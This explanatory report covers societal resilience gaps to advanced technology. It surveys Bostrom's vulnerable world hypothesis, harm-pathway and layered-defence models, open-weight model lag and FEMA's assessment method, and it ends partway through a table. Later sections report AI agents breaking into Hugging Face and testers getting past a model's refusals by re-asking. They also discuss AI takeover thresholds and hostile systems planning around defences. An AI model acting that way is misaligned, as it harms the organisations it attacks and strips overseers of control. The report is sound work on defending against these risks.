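# Civilisational resilience gaps: finding, ranking and closing society's weak points to advanced technology

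## What a resilience gap is

A resilience gap is the difference between the capacity a society would need to cope with a specified shock and the capacity it has. This is a working definition, because the literature has no settled meaning for the phrase. Resilience is the ability of a society or system to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. This report covers shocks from advanced technology. Most recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI), but the subject also includes synthetic biology, which lets people design and build genetic material, and quantum computing, which could one day break much of today's encryption.

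Suppose a town's waterworks has a backup generator with fuel for 8 hours. Somebody hacks the regional electricity grid, and the power stays off for 72 hours. The town needed 72 hours of backup and had 8, so its gap for that shock is 64 hours. The same town has no gap for an ordinary three-hour power cut. Because a gap depends on the shock, it makes little sense to call a country "fragile" without naming the shock.

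### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity

Disaster researchers break the problem into parts that also apply fairly well to technology. A *hazard* is an event or process that could do harm, such as an attack, an accident or a new pathogen. In the town, the hazard is the attack on the grid. *Exposure* means the people, services and assets that the hazard can reach. In the town, these include every household on the mains, the hospital and the school kitchens.

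*Vulnerability* means the background conditions that make exposed people or systems likely to suffer harm. *Vulnerability* (2017), an entry in the glossary of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), covers physical, social, economic and environmental conditions. Two towns with identical water pipes can differ greatly in vulnerability if one has many dialysis patients or many families who cannot afford bottled water.

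*Coping capacity* is the means available to respond and recover during and just after a shock. The town's coping capacity includes its generator, its water tankers and the two engineers who still know how to run the pumps by hand. UN ISDR (2003), an earlier UN disaster glossary, adds that people have to manage these resources in normal times as well as in a crisis. Many backup generators fail for lack of this routine management. *Adaptive capacity* is the ability to change policies, systems and habits over years so that later shocks do less harm. The town has it if the council can pass and fund a rule requiring 72 hours of fuel.

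*Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*, a glossary on a Dominican government website, defines a disaster as a serious disruption that arises when hazardous events interact with exposure, vulnerability and capacity. A hazard alone is therefore not enough to cause a disaster, and a society that can do nothing about the hazard may still be able to do a lot about the other three factors.

The boundaries between the parts are blurry in practice. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) apply vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity to AI risks, and they acknowledge that the first two overlap. They count a health system's everyday capacity under vulnerability and its emergency response under coping capacity, though the same nurses may supply both. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did nothing in response,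 which would have been cleaner, but judged that definition too hard to apply.

### What people mean by resilience

The word "resilience" is hard to define. The UN's definition, in UNDRR's *Resilience* (2017), includes both the ability to "transform" and the "preservation and restoration" of a society's essential structures and functions, and these two aims can conflict. There is also no agreed way to measure resilience. The National Academies' *National Earthquake Resilience* (2011) found neither a consensus definition nor a standard metric for disaster resilience in the United States. Fourteen years later, Gandhi and colleagues report that people still use the word for an attribute, a process and an outcome.

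Engineers mostly use "resilience" to mean a return to normal. A resilient bridge or power grid loses little function under stress and recovers it quickly. Ecologists and many social scientists mean something closer to the ability to change while surviving, so a forest that grows back after a fire with a different mix of trees may count as resilient. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a resilient society as one with a strong capacity to repeat a cycle of assessing the risks from advanced AI, identifying and weighing possible responses, putting responses in place, and measuring whether they worked.

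What counts as a gap depends on which meaning of resilience is used. Suppose a bank identifies telephone customers by their voices, and thieves use AI voice-cloning software to empty a few hundred accounts. The bank shuts its phone line, refunds the customers and reopens the line the next morning. Under the engineering meaning, the bank did well and there may be no gap. Under the ecological meaning, it has a serious gap, because it restored the same system the thieves exploited and cannot easily switch to another. Under Bernardi and colleagues' meaning, it matters whether anyone at the bank knew that voice cloning had become cheap, compared the alternatives, or checked afterwards whether fraud fell. A bank that replaced voice checks for unrelated reasons would have closed the gap in its phone line but might be no better at noticing the next problem, which is also a gap under this meaning.

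All of these meanings are valid, but they suit different systems. A return to normal is a good goal for a water supply, but not for an identity check that no longer works. Much of the confusion in debates about resilience seems to come from people demanding one kind of resilience and measuring another.

### The area of lost function

The engineering meaning has one large advantage, which is that it yields a number. Michel Bruneau and colleagues, a group of earthquake engineers, proposed in 2003 to plot how well a service works over time, from 0 to 100 per cent, and to measure the area between full function and actual function:

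L = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, taken from the moment of the shock to full recovery

Here Q(t) is the percentage of normal function at time t, and L is the lost resilience. L stays small if function drops only a little (*robustness*) or returns quickly (*rapidity*). Bruneau and colleagues treat these two as ends, and treat *redundancy* (spare parts, second routes) and *resourcefulness* (people who can improvise and get what they need) as the means to them.

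Suppose a shock cuts a city's water service to 40 per cent, and the service then recovers steadily over 10 days. The loss is a triangle 60 points high and 10 days long, so L = ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percentage-point-days. If the city can tolerate a loss of 150, its resilience gap is 300 − 150 = 150. Halving the recovery time to 5 days reduces the loss to ½ × 60 × 5 = 150, which closes the gap. A sturdier system that falls only to 70 per cent and still takes 10 days to recover would also close it, since ½ × 30 × 10 = 150. The city can choose the cheaper option and set it as a *capability target*, a stated level of performance such as "full service within 5 days".

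Someone has to choose the tolerable loss of 150, because the mathematics can't determine how much water shortage is acceptable. Losses with the same area can also cause very different amounts of harm. A total outage for 3 days and a 10 per cent shortage for 30 days both come to 300, but a hospital can ration water during the shortage and may have to evacuate during the outage. The measure also takes normal service as its fixed standard, so a city gets no credit for rebuilding better until the next shock produces a smaller area.

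### When a gap becomes civilisational

Most gaps are local. Towns run short of water fairly often, and civilisation carries on, largely because help comes from outside. A gap matters for a whole civilisation when that help is no longer available, or when no help could restore what people lost.

The most obvious reason outside help can fall short is that too many places need it at once. A country can send tankers to one town but not to five hundred. The problem is worse when the threat spreads across borders, because a pathogen or malicious software can reach the neighbours who would otherwise have sent supplies, and no single government has authority over the response.

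In a *common-cause failure*, many systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or weakness. Suppose a hundred waterworks each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year and promise to help each other. If the failures are independent, about one works fails in a typical year and the other ninety-nine can help it. If all hundred run the same control software, and the 1 per cent is the chance that someone exploits a flaw in it, then in most years none fails, but in one year out of a hundred they all fail on the same day. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when every works fails at once, none can help the others.

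One service's failure can also disrupt another when the two share no parts. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. Checking only the airports would not have revealed this gap. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, uses the case to show how brittleness in one domain can create weakness in another.

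Irreversible damage is the last consideration, and probably the most important. If function never returns, the area of lost function grows without limit and no recovery plan can close the gap. Only resistance and absorption help against such a shock.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument that such a gap may already exist. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that before doing the physics. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had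 been enough, any angry student could have destroyed a city.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely enough that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in global GDP lasting more than a decade. In the units of the water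 example, that fall in GDP is a loss of over 500 percentage-point-years.

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by how the destruction comes about:

| Type | Mechanism | Bostrom's illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual carries it out | Nuclear bombs from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use a devastating capability | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
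| 2b | Very many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who meant no harm trigger it | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Type 1 depends on both how easy it is to cause destruction and how much destruction results. Bostrom doubts that civilisation is vulnerable if five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, since most cities would probably survive. It is vulnerable if the same five people need a year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. For Type 0 he cites the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, which American scientists expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Other scientists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would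 not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

Bostrom considers closing the gap by stopping technological development, which is hardly realistic and would be ruinous, or by changing people's motives. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to cause devastation, so the odds should be spread evenly over powers of ten. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, that is about 8,000 people worldwide. Halving that number to 4,000 removes log 2 / log 8,000, or roughly 8 per cent, of the range between 1 and 8,000 on a logarithmic scale.

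That leaves what he calls two "governance gaps": the lack of extremely effective preventive policing within states, and the lack of strong governance between them. In his deliberately disturbing picture of the policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the feeds, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He also argues that waiting for a clear threat is risky, because such a system would take many years to build and there might be only days of warning.

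The main objection is that the proposed safeguards could themselves be catastrophic. A government with total surveillance could make itself impossible to remove, and a world government that fell into bad hands would leave no place where an alternative could develop. Bostrom grants all this. He says he is not weighing the overall balance, and he regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he finds it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that totalitarian rule radicalises people and so may enlarge the group that the surveillance is meant to stop. He would rather map the space of possible technologies in advance and work to limit totalitarian movements.

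Ćirković's argument is plausible, but his main example is a character in a science-fiction novel, and Bostrom's own arithmetic weakens the argument. If halving the residual changes the risk by less than a tenth, doubling it shouldn't change the risk much either. That reply doesn't address the worry about permanent capture of power, which seems to be the larger problem for Bostrom's remedies. The economist Robin Hanson also doubts the premise. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that the damage small groups can do with guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking has increased over time, and he warns that extreme cases make bad policy.

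Bostrom gives little space to resilience in the ordinary sense in his list of remedies, but his definitions leave room for it. On his account, a period of vulnerability ends when protective technology makes it affordable to stop the damage. A pathogen that would kill billions in a world without early detection, good masks or fast vaccines might kill far fewer in a world that had them, and it would then no longer be a black ball. This approach doesn't require everyone to wear a surveillance camera. Whether it is possible depends on the technology, and Bostrom notes that there may be no adequate protection against nuclear weapons.

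### Why advanced technology strains resilience

Societies usually adapt to new dangers, but slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to bring in measures against smoking after its harms were widely understood. They expect adapting to advanced AI to be harder because of the pace of change, the possible scale of the effects and the indirect ways it can cause harm.

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 is an example of how quickly a capability can spread. In 2020, the computing power to train it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, by one estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. The *adaptation buffer* is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Any defence has to be ready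 within that time, so a measure that takes ten years to build is of little use against a capability that spreads in two.

Wide diffusion also weakens the usual method of control, which is to restrict the technology itself. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and ban users. But the developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. Small teams can remove the safeguards cheaply, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can take back the release. Open releases benefit research and competition, and a society that could withstand more misuse could allow more of them.

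The greatest difficulty may be uncertainty about the *harm pathway*, the chain of steps from a technology's existence, through its use, to damage in society. Doctors now understand well how smoking causes cancer, but Bernardi and colleagues describe the causal role of AI as often indirect, diffuse and unpredictable. For instance, if automation pushed many people out of work, the resulting discontent could make a society unstable, which would be harder to repair than the early job losses. By the time anyone had established the pathway, the easiest time to act might have passed. An unclear pathway also makes gaps harder to measure, because without a stated shock there is no demand to compare with capacity, and people too easily treat the unknown gap as zero.

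### The state of AI resilience in 2026

Bengio and colleagues define societal resilience as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. They group protective measures by these four abilities. Against AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, multi-factor authentication helps an organisation resist. Splitting a network into segments helps it absorb an intrusion while critical services keep running, offline backups let it recover, and incident reporting helps everyone adapt.

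In February 2026 they judged current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Incident response protocols for cybersecurity are relatively mature, but software that detects AI-generated content is still at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against AI-related harms, and what works in one country may fail in another with a different language, income level or set of institutions. Researchers are also unsure which risks are most likely or most serious, which makes it hard to design measures for any of them.

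Funding for resilience had begun to arrive, but it was small compared with investment in AI itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, offered seed grants worth up to £4 million in total for projects to safeguard societal systems. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, far more than the British grants, but "AI resilience" is only one of several causes the pledge covers. Bengio and colleagues say funding falls short because everyone gains a little from a more resilient society, so no single company has much reason to pay for it.

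AI could help close gaps as well as open them, by finding software flaws before attackers do or by speeding up vaccine development. Attackers can use the same abilities, and Bengio and colleagues consider the balance between offence and defence unsettled. They cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

A resilience measure that hasn't been tested may still work. Research on natural disasters, health and business suggests that resilience measures can reduce vulnerability and improve recovery, and some of those lessons should apply to advanced technology. For example, an offline backup restores a server equally well whether a person or an AI system wrote the malware. But there is much less reason to assume that a detector trained on last year's synthetic video will recognise synthetic video made this year.

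## Tracing how a technology does harm and where it can be stopped

Anyone looking for resilience gaps must first choose a system, a shock and a time horizon. For the waterworks, the system is the town's water supply, the shock is a 72-hour power cut after a cyberattack, and the horizon might be the next three years. The choice of shock matters because a feature that helps against one can hurt against another. An island can keep out a pathogen more easily than a country with land borders, but it may run short of medicines if shipping stops. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, covers nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks and several other shocks, and finds nowhere resilient to all of them. Australia does well across the widest range, but it would still need trade and international cooperation to continue.

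The time horizon matters more for AI than for earthquakes. An earthquake fault will be about as dangerous in three years as it is today, but AI models improve so quickly that a defence adequate this year may be useless in two years.

The next job is to write out the harm pathway and mark every step that has no working defence. A defence doesn't count as working if it exists only in a policy document or won't be ready until two years after the attackers are.

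### From a new capability to damage

Bernardi and colleagues divide the harm pathway into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. They illustrate these steps with a spear phishing attack on an arms manufacturer. In spear phishing, a criminal sends an email tailored to one person to trick them into giving away a password or other access.

| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
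| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | A company builds a general-purpose AI model that can write persuasive emails | The company trains the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | Criminals get access to the model | The company releases it in stages and bans customers who abuse it |
| Use | A criminal uses the model to send spear-phishing emails to the manufacturer's staff | *Avoidance:* the manufacturer makes staff names and contact details hard to find, and the state makes punishment likely |
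| Initial harm | An employee falls for an email, and the criminal gets into sensitive files | *Defence:* staff get training and software warnings, and only a few can open the files, with a colleague's approval |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die | *Remedy:* the manufacturer keeps false documents among the real ones, and the government gives engineers reasons not to work for the foreign state |

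The remedy involving engineers works because documents are often not enough to build a weapon. The foreign state may also need people who know things that nobody wrote down.

Measures at the development and diffusion steps change which AI models exist or who can get them. Avoidance, defence and remedy measures leave the available models as they are and change something else in society. Bernardi and colleagues call the first group "capability-modifying" interventions and the second adaptation. Climate policy has a similar split between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

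An intervention is named after the step it blocks, even if people carry it out at a different time. A prison sentence comes after the crime, but it counts as avoidance because the threat of it deters the next criminal. The false documents have to be in place months before the attack, but they count as a remedy because they only matter once the thief is inside.

Suppose the manufacturer trains its staff every year and runs a good email filter, but publishes its staff directory, lets every engineer open every design file and keeps no false documents. It has some defence, little avoidance and no remedy. If nobody has checked whether the training works against emails written by a current AI model, the defence is uncertain too. Unlike a general worry about "AI and national security", the map shows where to look first.

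A real pathway has branches. A criminal could bribe an employee instead of sending emails, and could use the stolen files for blackmail instead of selling them. Bernardi and colleagues suggest choosing one step, such as unauthorised access to the files, then listing the uses that could lead to it and the impacts that could follow. This helps to find defences that cover several branches. An email filter doesn't stop a bribed employee, but requiring two people to approve access to the files makes both routes harder.

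The right remedy also depends on the impact. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post by one of the same researchers, applies the framework to spear phishing for money, where the remedy is insurance or compensation. A victim who gets a full refund loses little except time, but a refund cannot recover a stolen weapon design. Two pathways can therefore be the same up to the initial harm and still leave gaps of very different sizes.

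Bernardi and colleagues note that any real case has a huge number of causal steps, which people could sort into the framework's five categories in several equally valid ways. They also don't claim that the interventions they list would work. The chain is good for finding a missing defence, but not for judging whether an existing one is strong enough.

### Layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence that a threat would have to break through to kill everyone. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction, for instance because some people live in remote places or have several years of stored food. The paper uses "resilience" only for this last layer, which is much narrower than the usual meaning.

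The probability p that a particular threat causes extinction within a given period is

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the threat gets past prevention, g is the probability that it then gets past response, and e is the probability that it then gets past the last layer. With invented numbers, if c is 0.1, g is 0.5 and e is 0.2, then p = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1 per cent. Halving any one of the three halves the result to 0.5 per cent.

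For this reason Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which probability they can halve the most times, rather than which they can cut by the most percentage points. In the example, cutting g by 10 points, from 0.5 to 0.4, only reduces p to 0.8 per cent, while cutting e by 10 points reduces p to 0.5 per cent. A probability close to 1 is usually hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is almost certain to be global whatever people do in response, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food. For most other threats, each layer gets harder to improve as the cheap measures run out, so a large budget should cover all three layers, though a small one may run out before spreading it makes sense.

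The same formula works for harms short of extinction, such as a region losing its water supply for a month, if the layers are suitably defined. Speed tends to matter most in the response layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a threat can get past this layer by spreading before anyone notices, by moving too fast for people to react, or by making cooperation harder. They also advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer, which organisations probably ignore quite often.

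Multiplying the three numbers gives the right answer only if g and e are conditional probabilities, meaning that they describe how well the later layers hold when the earlier ones have already failed. In practice, different people tend to assess each layer separately and under average conditions, so the resulting estimate can be badly wrong when one cause weakens several layers together.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a major international crisis. In a crisis more people want to attack, governments stop sharing information, and stocks of food and medicine are already low:

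| | c | g | e | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal conditions (90 per cent) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| Crisis (10 per cent) | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.340 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.037 |

Each layer has the same average failure rate as before, so three separate assessors would report 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, and anyone who multiplied their figures would get 1 per cent. The true probability is 3.7 per cent, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the crisis. Multiplying gives the right answer if each figure is the chance that a layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. Here those figures are about 0.1, 0.73 and 0.51. But hardly anyone measures a layer while another is failing, so they are rarely available.

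Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers. In their example, travel restrictions during a pandemic could improve the response but weaken the last layer by slowing research on a treatment. They also want planners to look for "risk factors", such as bad global governance, which may kill nobody directly but weaken defences against many threats. A map of gaps should therefore mark the people, suppliers and conditions that several defences share, as well as the steps with no defence.

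### How long defenders have

A defence also has to be ready in time. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, calls the time available the adaptation buffer. She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers whichever models are the most advanced at the time, and these stay expensive because the frontier keeps moving. A fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. Once one developer has reached a fixed level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, as it did with GPT-3. Terrorists can use any model that is good enough for their purpose, even if it isn't the most advanced, and the number of such models grows each year.

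Open-weight models give a rough measure of the buffer, since their release is permanent. The research organisation Epoch AI compares open and closed models on an index that combines many tests, and its *Open-weight models* page adds a newer figure for hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The technology news site The Decoder reports another estimate, by Lyptus Research.

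| Source | Ability | Date of estimate | How far open-weight models trail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Through most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

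AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need over ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model that was nearly seven months older. No one was defending the simulated networks, so the results compare the models with each other but don't show how they would do against a well-defended target such as a well-run bank. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

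It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking, because Epoch's general figure has risen slightly while AISI's hacking figure has fallen. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. Around six months seems a reasonable working assumption for hacking, though it could easily be off by a few months either way.

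The lag in release dates is only part of the buffer, because people also need hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A lone amateur may therefore have to wait longer than a criminal gang that can rent servers. Price would do little to stop the gang. AISI puts the cost of one long run on its simulated network at about $85 for the closed models it compared and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

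Suppose a region's hospitals need 12 months to replace a type of remote-access software that a new closed model can break into, and the buffer is 6 months. If the hospitals start on the day the model appears, they finish 6 months after attackers get the same ability:

exposed time = time needed − buffer − advance warning = 12 − 6 − 0 = 6 months

There are three ways to shrink this number. The hospitals could work faster, perhaps by starting with their emergency departments. Someone could delay the spread of the ability. Or forecasters could predict the ability before it appears, so the work starts earlier. Three months of warning would cut the exposed time to three months. Toner favours limited delays and better forecasts, and praises AI companies for running trials that measure how much their models help novices with biological weapons.

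Delays so far have been short. According to the news report *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model in 2026 for two weeks of testing with vetted security partners. This is a welcome precedent, but in the example it would only shorten the hospitals' exposure from six months to five and a half.

The example also understates the hospitals' difficulty by giving them only one problem. If a new ability of this kind appeared every 6 months and the hospitals took 12 months to fix the problem each one created, they would always have two projects running and would never catch up.

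Sometimes the relevant buffer is far shorter than the one between models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The public fixes revealed where the flaws were, and the buffer lasted only until users got the next update.

### The case against relying on restrictions

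Such a short buffer may be a reason to try to stop dangerous models from spreading at all, an approach Toner calls nonproliferation. Its supporters want governments to track advanced chips, developers to guard model weights against theft, and safeguards to block harmful requests. Toner agrees that the threat is serious and thinks each of these measures may have a place, but she objects to making indefinite restriction the main plan.

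Her argument rests on falling costs. She asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year, at lower enrichment. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, adds that actual nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and could be enforced only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Once an AI capability is cheap, there is no closely comparable bottleneck to control.

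Safeguards on the models also have gaps. Bernardi and colleagues note that some developers choose to release models without safeguards, users find ways round those that exist, and model weights can leak. Meta's Llama model appeared online one week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times.

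Restrictions also block good uses. A model without virology knowledge is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a student or a vaccine researcher. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into it in 2026. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence built to beat one attack can then protect against a vast number of others. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated. He says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can, and that the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly.

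Papadatos seems right about hospitals. Delangue's example involves a technology company with skilled staff, and most organisations that attackers can reach are more like the hospital. Papadatos's argument supports delaying a release until hospitals are ready, but it doesn't show that anyone can delay it for ever. The two sides may disagree less about delay than they seem to. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to hold back new capabilities for a year or two, which she also supports.

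The argument against restrictions is weaker for the most advanced models. Training one can take hundreds of thousands of leading chips, which a government can track much more easily than it can find eight chips in someone's basement.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Societies usually adapt by trial and error. Road deaths in Britain began to fall around 1970, after many thousands of people had died, the country had brought in seatbelts and speed limits, and attitudes to drink-driving had changed. Societies cannot learn this way from a harm that ends civilisation the first time it happens, and no one would be left to pay compensation.

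Loss of control of AI systems is the case that worries people most. If a highly capable AI system pursued its own goals and people could no longer stop it, the remedy column of the map might be blank. Supporters of adaptation largely concede this. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some pathways could cause permanent damage even if they go unchecked only briefly. Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover, because humanity has long experience of bad people with powerful tools but has never dealt with machines smarter than itself.

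One reply is that not every loss of control is permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort the scenarios in the literature by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction. The Hugging Face break-in probably counts as deviation. The company recovered, so ordinary defence and remedy were of some use.

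Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "loss of control" means. Stix and colleagues found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for people regaining control, while the *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases with no clear way to regain it. Asking for recovery plans makes sense under the European definition, but the report's definition nearly rules recovery out. Agreeing on a definition doesn't help with loss of control in the report's stricter sense, which is what the objection is about.

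A better reply is that remedy is only one kind of adaptation. In the layered model, an irreversible harm is one where the last layer always fails, so e = 1. With the earlier numbers, the probability of disaster rises from 1 per cent to 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 5 per cent, but halving either remaining factor still halves it. Bernardi and colleagues describe a gradual case in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem more efficient, without anyone intending harm. Regulators could avoid this by limiting automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy. Audits, human approval and protection for whistleblowers could defend against it. Government agencies could also remove a harmful AI decision-maker, much as competition authorities break up a cartel, but only while they still have the power.

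Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* takes this idea further by proposing to raise the "takeover threshold", the point at which an AI system has enough capability to disempower humanity. The threshold depends on the world as well as on the AI system. A system that could take over a society with unguarded laboratories, officials who are easy to blackmail and no way to switch off a data centre might fail in one that had fixed these weaknesses. The charity wants reliable shutdown mechanisms, clear containment plans, training to help key people resist bribery and manipulation, and a ban on advanced AI in areas such as nuclear weapons control. It also suggests guaranteeing some resources to AI systems that cooperate, so that even a system with bad goals would have less reason to seize everything.

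This answers the claim that resilience can do nothing about takeover, and many of the measures would be worth having anyway. How much they would reduce the risk is much less certain. Suppose AI capability rises by 10 points a year on some scale, and these measures raise the threshold for takeover from 100 to 115. That delays the danger by 18 months. It removes the danger only if the threshold keeps rising as fast as capability, or if somebody uses the 18 months to make the systems safe. Nobody knows where the threshold is, and a live test would be reckless. Unlike a flood, a hostile AI system could also study the defences and plan around them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise this difficulty for any threat that deliberately tries to reach everyone. Founders Pledge argues that resilience is likely to be more tractable than prevention, but it offers little evidence for this and is raising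 money for such work.

Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability, resources and access that a single malfunction could lead to loss of control. They doubt that solving alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend, would remove the danger, because ordinary faults would still occur. They advise holding the vulnerability in permanent suspension by limiting where AI systems operate, what tools they have and what they may do without permission. This is mostly avoidance, in Bernardi and colleagues' terms. The advice is sensible, but the limits would be very hard to maintain permanently. If they had a 1 per cent chance of failing catastrophically each year, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent.

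So the objection applies to remedy, but not to adaptation as a whole. It also makes restricting frontier models more useful against takeover than against phishing. Society can let models capable of phishing spread and repair much of the damage. It can't do that with takeover, and the models that first pose the danger will probably be frontier models, which are the easiest to restrict. Restriction would still only delay the danger for a limited time. The level of capability a takeover requires is fixed, as it is for phishing, and if costs keep falling, models at that level will eventually be cheap enough to run almost anywhere.

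## Setting a target and measuring the shortfall

Measuring the shortfall starts with a target for how strong each defence needs to be, which a map of the harm pathway doesn't show. For example, whether two water tankers are enough for a town depends on how many people would need water and how soon.

Emergency managers tend to pick a specific shock, set a target for it and count what they have. Researchers who compare whole countries more often collect *indicators*, measurable quantities that stand in for capacities nobody can observe directly, and may combine them into a single score. Indicators are cheaper and cover more ground, but they are worse at finding a particular gap, and evidence is mixed on whether countries with better scores do better in a crisis.

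### FEMA's procedure

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has used the target method for over a decade. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) traces the system to a 2006 law, passed the year after Hurricane Katrina, that required the country to work towards a target level of preparedness. FEMA's guide to the method, *CPG 201* (2020), pairs two assessments. In the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA), a community decides what it should be able to do. In the Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR), it compares that target with what it can do now.

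Communities have a financial reason to take part. The research organisation RAND notes that FEMA requires the assessments for certain grants. PolicyRisk's *FEMA Surveys States on Disaster Prep* (2026) reports that FEMA proposed in February 2026 to continue the annual reporting unchanged.

The procedure was designed mostly with storms and earthquakes in mind, but it works for an attack on technology too. Here it is for an imaginary city of 200,000 people, with invented numbers:

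| Step | The city's answer |
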